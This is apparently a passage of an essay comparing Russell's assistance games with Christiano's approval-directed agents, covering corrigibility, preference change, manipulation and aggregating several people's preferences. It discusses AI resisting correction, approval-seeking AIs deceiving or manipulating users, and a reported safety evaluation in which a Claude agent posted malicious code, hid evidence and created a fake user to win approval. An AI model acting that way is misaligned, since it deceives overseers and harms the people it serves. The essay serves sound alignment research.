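Both assistants can be described mathematically as assistance games. The game describes an act-based agent if the discount factor is 0, so that only the current step counts, and the reward parameter θ encodes how Ben would rate each possible action on reflection. Such an agent gains nothing from learning about θ for later steps, so it asks a question only if Ben would rate asking highly. This matches Christiano's account of the off button, where the AI stops because the user wants it to, not for the information.

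The dispute is about whether θ should represent a ranking of complete futures or a rating of the next action. If Ben reflected perfectly, his rating of an action would already account for all its later effects, so both versions of θ would recommend the same action. Christiano agrees that the distinction between short-term and long-term preferences matters little for an AI that estimates preferences-on-reflection perfectly. The distinction matters for the kinds of errors a real AI makes.

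### How far ahead to optimize

Wei Dai sees a basic tension between deferring to people's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long run. People make strategic mistakes, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that understands people's goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. The loss grows if AIs with other goals are ready to exploit the mistakes.

Christiano's reply depends on IDA. The AI that people end up using would learn from an overseer even more capable than itself, so it would judge which resources are worth having as well as its rivals do. *Approval directed agents*, his earlier account of the approval-based version, likewise lets the overseer's hypothetical rating draw on hindsight, powerful computers, many assistants and very long deliberation.

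*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) supports the goal but gives reasons to doubt the method. A person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so a useful AI might need billions or trillions of judgements. Humans can't make that many, so a learned imitation of a human judge has to make them instead, and it may be wrong. The imitation also shares the judge's ignorance. If the AI is inventing a new technology, its plans may contain concepts that the judge has never heard of.

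In *Paul Christiano*, an interview (Patel, 2026), Christiano now puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. If it did arrive that soon, users would have little time to become the intellectual peers his proposal needs. Researchers could test how much foresight is lost when people, with AI help, approve each step of a long simulated project, such as running a company for ten years. They would compare the result with that of an AI that plans for the final outcome. For Christiano's proposal to work, the gap between the two results must stay small as the AI becomes more capable than its judges.

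### What a wrong model of the user costs

*Corrigibility* directly criticizes CIRL. Christiano argues that the machine and the person become adversaries if the machine's way of inferring values differs even slightly from what the person would conclude on reflection. He thinks such a difference is quite likely, because the machine's model of the person will inevitably be wrong in some way. Rohin Shah, who summarized Russell's book while a graduate student at CHAI, agrees that a completely correct model of how behaviour reflects preferences sounds extremely hard to build. Shah thinks it's plausible that a machine's uncertainty would let people correct its mistakes as they came up, but he doesn't think it's obvious that this would be enough.

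Yudkowsky doubts that the act-based design is any more forgiving. As Christiano reports the objection, an AI trained to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but have a different idea of utility than they do. It could then kill its users because that scored best. Christiano answers that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the AI only has to notice that it is bad, or at least uncertain.

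Ryan Carey replied that Christiano's claim holds for the kinds of action people normally take, but may fail when an AI searches for the best action of any kind. Suppose the AI badly overrates one action in a million. It will hardly ever meet one when choosing among ten familiar actions. But a search of a billion actions will include about a thousand overrated ones, and the AI will probably pick one of them because they score so well. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects similar concerns that such an AI might end up maximizing a score after all.

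Carey's point seems right, and Christiano's AI faces a further difficulty. It has to predict both that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button, which is easy, and what they would want after long reflection, which is much harder. Wei Dai notes in a list that an AI may correctly learn that the user wants to be able to correct it now, but still resist correction if it extrapolates the user's "actual" preferences wrongly. Christiano has accepted that it may be safer to make the AI accept correction in every case, even where people on reflection would prefer otherwise. That would bring his proposal close to Carey's separate shutdown module.

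Researchers could test this dispute by adding increasingly large errors to a model of human preferences. They would give copies of each version to an AI that plans over whole futures and to an act-based AI, which picks its next action by predicted approval. They could then measure how often each AI resists correction, and repeat the test with wider searches. If the act-based AI resists less than the planner only when its search is narrow, most of its safety comes from the narrow search.

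### Whether the AI gains a reason to steer the user

A CIRL machine still pursues a goal, which is that humans get what they want. One online commenter compared it to a machine designed to make a racing car go as fast as possible. The CIRL machine studies how a person responds to different experiences, just as the other machine studies how the engine responds to different fuels. The comparison leaves out that the person supplies the goal and benefits when the machine achieves it. Even so, as the bad draft showed, a machine that plans over Ben's whole life treats his next decision as one more thing it can influence. This is true even if his preferences never change.

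An act-based agent can have the same fault. Demski pointed out in 2018 that an AI that maximizes the approval it will receive has a reason to deceive or brainwash the person whose approval it seeks. He saw Christiano's approval-based design as the remedy, because it has the *current* person judge a plan before the AI carries it out. The 2026 reassessment takes up this idea. A brainwashed Ben might be delighted, but Ben as he is now would reject the plan. The reassessment compares this to someone who admires an honest friend. They could win the friend's real approval by tricking the friend into thinking them honest, but they imagine the friend being appalled by the plan, so they tend not to do it.

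Researchers could test whether the planning horizon matters by giving both kinds of AI the same chances to influence a user covertly and varying only how far ahead each one plans. If longer planning leads to more manipulation, even when the AI accurately models how much people dislike being manipulated, that would count against Russell's proposal.

### Who may overrule a request

Russell's machine may refuse Ben because of what it believes he wants from his life. Christiano's may also refuse him, because what Ben would want on reflection can differ from what he wants at midnight. Christiano argued that if a well-calibrated AI decided not to defer, it would be right on average. Rice objected that people would often be unhappy with such an AI, because reflection is meant to change some of their judgements. Christiano replied that he meant a person's "actual" preferences, and that he would rather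 have an AI that satisfied his own actual preferences than any other kind. This argument is much the same as Russell's, and it gives Ben no more say over whether the machine refuses him.

Wei Dai notes that an AI built by IDA would serve a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and perhaps government agencies, so calling it correctable by the user is misleading. An essay assistant might refuse Ben's request because its developer forbids cheating, regardless of what Ben would want on reflection.

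Follow-up studies could test how well machines judge when to overrule people. Researchers could randomly grant or refuse requests that an assistant predicts people will regret, then ask those people a year later whether they would have chosen to have the request granted or refused. Frequent regret among people whose requests were granted would support refusals. It wouldn't settle who has the right to refuse, and a year of using the assistant might change people's answers.

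### High scores and real help

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He warned of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) relays the two researchers' view that RLHF is only a temporary fix, because it gives an AI an incentive to get a high score and doesn't teach it to help people.

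Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

The ratings used in RLHF are preferences-as-elicited. If Ben doesn't check the sources in his essay, he will give a good rating to one with invented sources, and training on his ratings will reward the invention. The fake user in Christiano's example similarly made approval easier to get without making the code more acceptable. Training on what people approve therefore doesn't by itself produce the AI Christiano proposed, and nobody can observe preferences-on-reflection directly. According to Patel, Christiano still wants an AI that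 does what people ask in the way they mean it. He expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

In principle, Russell's design has an advantage here, because an assistance-game machine treats Ben's rating as evidence about θ and would give it little weight if it had data showing that he hadn't checked the sources. But developers also need a score to train such a machine. AssistanceZero got its score from a simulation that contained the correct blueprint, and no blueprint exists of what Ben wants from his life. Developers could at least measure how much reflection helps by training one model on instant ratings and another on ratings from people who had a day, expert advice and AI tools to check each answer. If the second model also learned to fool its raters, more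 careful rating alone wouldn't close the gap between what people approve and what helps them.

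## When preferences change and when people disagree

People's preferences change with experience, and other people and machines can change them. Russell calls this plasticity. Each example so far has followed one person whose preferences stay the same. The 2016 definition of the assistance game also keeps preferences fixed, since θ never changes during play.

### Which year's self to serve

In 2022 Russell asked whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022, those they will have in 2035, or some average of the two. He also warned that a machine could gradually mold people's preferences "in directions that make them easier to satisfy", as propaganda already does. Preventing all change wouldn't solve the problem, because newborns have nothing like an adult's preferences. Russell suspects that people acquire theirs partly through something like inverse reinforcement learning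 (IRL), by absorbing preferences that would explain the behavior of people around them.

Suppose a machine chooses what Ana watches in the evenings. It can leave her tastes alone, nudge her towards undemanding shows, or condition her so strongly that she wants nothing else. She rates the three futures as follows:

| | Ana today | Ana in ten years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
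| Nudged | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Strongly conditioned | 2 | 12 | 7 |

A machine that serves the later Ana will nudge her. One that serves today's Ana, or the average of the two, will leave her alone if nudging is all it can do. But if conditioning her can raise her later rating to 12, a machine that serves the average will condition her. Averaging therefore rewards the machine for more thorough manipulation.

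The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose book *Choosing for Changing Selves* Russell cites, defends using a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. Giving today's Ana more weight makes manipulation harder. If today's Ana has weight w, conditioning gives a higher average once her later rating exceeds (6 − 2w)/(1 − w), which is 10 when w is 0.5 and 42 when w is 0.9. Pettigrew's proposal is for people making decisions about their own lives, who usually can't choose their future ratings. A machine that could set them at will would exceed any such threshold, unless the ratings had a ceiling.

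Serving only Ana's current preferences removes that incentive, but it would also block much of education. At fifteen she might rate a life full of poetry at 2, and after some years with a good teacher at 9, the same ratings as for the undemanding shows.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, who helped create the assistance game, study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the machine's actions can change θ. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob rates each step with conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at 10. Once he believes them, he rates each step with them at 100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, leaving him alone for three steps scores 30, and showing him conspiracy theories for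 three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

The original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer. The believer wants to see it always, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, so the designers have to decide which ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a fault in each:

| Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
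|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because his later ratings outweigh his first one |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to what they wanted then, and may still change them in ways they come to hate |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, and may still influence them badly |
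| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | The AI can often do nothing at all |
| The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it may still change the person |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | The versions often disagree so much that only inaction passes |

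Serving the person's starting preferences has the least obvious fault. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10.

Planning less far ahead, as an act-based agent does, removes some of these incentives. Converting Bob isn't worthwhile over one or two steps, for example. Clickbait is the opposite case, because it benefits an AI that looks one step ahead but not one that takes into account that disappointed users will trust it less. Unlike clicks, Christiano's ratings on reflection would reflect that loss of trust.

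In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energized, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule based only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. The model leaves out whatever makes one influence acceptable and the other not.

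### Preferences about how one changes

Russell's definition of preference can restore that information. A film of Ana's whole life would show how her tastes changed as well as what she ended up watching. She might give a rating of 2 to a future in which a machine secretly conditions her and 8 to one in which a teacher openly introduces her to poetry, even though both change her. A machine serving today's Ana would then leave her tastes alone unless it could help her find a teacher. Her ratings would protect her from manipulation without a separate rule against it.

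Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen an objective for a person whose preferences change, they can rewrite the problem as one with a fixed reward, provided the state records the whole history. A constant θ can therefore represent Ana's views about how she should change. But the proof doesn't establish which objective to choose, and in this example the designers chose to serve Ana as she is today.

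It is also unclear how often the machine should update its record of Ana's preferences. If it never does, it will still serve what she wanted at twenty when she is sixty. If it updates every morning, it can lead her through a thousand small changes, each acceptable to her that day, to a life she would have hated at the start. One compromise would be for the machine to adopt her new preferences only if they changed in ways she had accepted beforehand, such as through argument, friendship or experience. That seems better than any average of her earlier and later preferences, because the machine can't gain by raising her later ratings through methods she rejects now.

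The compromise depends on the first self having reasonable views about change. Somebody raised in a cult may accept only the cult's teaching as a legitimate influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot follows his present preferences, it will encourage those patterns. Young children have hardly any views about how they should change, so adults have to choose for them. A machine can therefore learn a good deal from whole-future preferences about how to treat an adult like Ana, but those preferences can't establish which self should decide.

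The existing guarantees about learning in these games don't cover a machine that changes its user's preferences either. The guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved holds only if nothing in the game influences θ. Ana may want tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, but not because of anything the assistant did on Monday. Without this restriction, the researchers prove, learning faces fundamental limits. Their proof concerns an adversary who picks each new preference in light of earlier rounds. That is a harsher case than ordinary human change, so better guarantees may be possible for people whose preferences shift in predictable ways.

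### How far machines move people

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how easily machines can change people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

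Other experiments confirm that open persuasion by AI is powerful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

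Covert persuasion had only a weak effect, which is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, since people can refuse a conversation they know is meant to persuade them. But political opinions are not preferences over a whole future, and Ana can change her mind about a tax without wanting a different life. The chatbot also had to wait for its topic to come up, whereas a household machine could influence what she does every day for decades. Russell worries about machines that change people by altering their surroundings, and this experiment tested only persuasion by argument.

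### Adding up everyone's preferences

Even if Ana's preferences never changed, a machine that affects other people would need to weigh her interests against theirs. Russell starts by counting everyone equally. In his exchange with Gardels, the editor of Noema, he gives the example of a simple utilitarian AI, which maximizes the sum of all humans' utilities.

Gardels argued that people share no single conception of the good life to align AI with. Russell, who opposes putting values into machines at all, replied that a sum of utilities already allows for such differences. If an action affects only people in China, the sum reflects what they want, and the same is true for Americans. If it affects both and they disagree, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether an AI, the United Nations, Microsoft or God. This answers the charge that Russell would impose one way of life on everybody. But adding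 up utilities with equal weights is itself a moral position that many of the people being counted reject.

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. If each person's preferences and the machine's all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever every person does, his theorem implies that the machine must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't set the weights, but Harsanyi argued that they should be equal because an impartial person would choose as if they had the same chance of being anyone.

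Giving people's preferences equal weight means little without a common unit to measure them in, and choices among gambles don't supply one. Suppose a town can build a park, which Ana values at 8 and Ben at 4, or a theatre, which she values at 5 and he values at 6. The park has the higher total, 12 to 11. Doubling all of Ben's numbers describes the same preferences, but now the theatre has the higher total, 17 to 16. The designers could instead score each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1, but then, in a choice between a theatre and a dialysis clinic, Ben's mild wish for a theatre would count as much as Ana's need for dialysis.

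Some preferences seem to deserve no weight. If a thousand people would each gain 1 from watching a man suffer, and he would lose 500, the total is higher if he suffers. Harsanyi wanted to exclude such preferences. Russell told Gardels that, "every time", a person's right to life outweighs a religious belief that requires killing them. Simply adding up preferences doesn't guarantee this, because enough believers could outweigh one victim. To guarantee it, somebody has to decide what the sum may include. Russell also points out that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. That is true of human extinction, his main concern, but a wrong decision could still do serious harm to the victim.

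Status goods raise a different problem. If Ana and Ben each want the bigger house, only one of them can have it, even if both houses are enlarged. A machine could raise their total satisfaction by making them care less about houses, but Russell warns against molding people's preferences in this way. He lists status goods, malicious preferences and comparing different people's utilities among the open problems for his approach.

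### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that people agree on the probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what changes when people disagree. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour.

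Splitting the cake is worth 20 to each of them. But both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from that policy. A robot that always gives them equal weight can't follow that policy. When the cake is red, the robot scores giving it all to Alice at 0.5 × 30 = 15 and splitting it at 20, so it splits the cake.

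To follow the policy they both prefer, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has just seen. After the robot sees a red cake, the weights are 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice everything now scores 27, and splitting still scores 20. If the two had started with the same beliefs, the weights would have stayed equal and Harsanyi's fixed-weight sum would have been correct.

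This arrangement is sensible for two people who know they disagree and want to bet on it, but it fits badly with counting everyone equally. After ten independent observations like this one, all in Alice's favour, her weight would be about 3.5 billion times Bob's. The bet also lowers the total that a utilitarian AI is meant to maximize, since it produces 30 whatever the colour, while splitting produces 40. Critch and Russell suggest applications such as contracts, treaties and joint ventures, where the parties can agree to the terms. A machine serving all of humanity would include children and people with little access to information, who have not agreed to any bet and could lose nearly all their influence because of mistaken beliefs.

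### Reasons to exaggerate

In the original game, Ana has no reason to mislead the machine, because they share a payoff. That changes when the machine serves several people. Suppose Ana likes a room at 20 degrees and Ben likes it at 24. The machine lets each of them control the heating for an hour, then holds the room at the average of the two settings. If both are honest, it chooses 22. If Ben sets the heating to 28 during his hour, it chooses 24, which is what he wants.

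No averaging rule removes this problem in general. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to machines that learn from several people's demonstrations. When the demonstrations matter little in themselves, only three kinds of rule can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do: rules that allow just two outcomes, rules that let one person choose, and rules that pick at random among rules of those two kinds. In a simulated grid world, the researchers also found demonstrations that pulled the machine towards one person's preferences at the other's expense.

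In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) connect this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from messages on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages. The paper's proposed remedy is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. To exaggerate, Ben has to sit in the room at 28 degrees. If each degree away from his ideal causes him 1 unit of discomfort per hour and the machine then controls the heating for one hour, he suffers 2 units by being honest and 4 by exaggerating.

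The researchers prove that honesty is always best if people care enough about the direct results of their own demonstrations. In an example with three voters and three options, giving those results the same weight as the machine's action cuts the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. But the remedy weakens as the machine does more. If it controls the heating for three hours, Ben loses 6 if he is honest and still loses 4 if he exaggerates. Russell's machines might act for years on what they learn from a short period of observation, which would give people a strong reason to exaggerate.

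### Agreed norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its role instead of aiming at the sum of people's preferences. The people with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on these standards. An essay assistant, for instance, might follow rules that students, teachers and parents could all accept.

This handles sadistic preferences better than summing preferences does, because the victim would never agree to a rule that allowed the suffering. It also makes plasticity easier to handle. People could agree that an assistant must not secretly change what its users want, without first deciding whether the present or the future Ana has more authority. Carroll and colleagues similarly hope for assistance that people find acceptable even if no theory can show it is optimal. They observe that people usually manage to help friends whose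 wishes change.

In a negotiation, Ben can exaggerate as easily as he can at the thermostat, and children and future generations can't take part. The rules would also leave many choices open. If they allow a town's planning machine to build either the park or the theatre, the machine still has to weigh Ana's preferences against Ben's. Russell's point about trade-offs applies to any system that makes such choices.

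The most promising arrangement is probably for agreed rules to set limits and for machines to weigh people's preferences within them. Russell's remark about the right to life already takes this form. This arrangement would amend his first principle, though, because satisfying preferences would no longer be the machine's only objective. He could answer that most people want such limits, so the sum of preferences already includes them, but this protects a minority only while enough other people want it protected.
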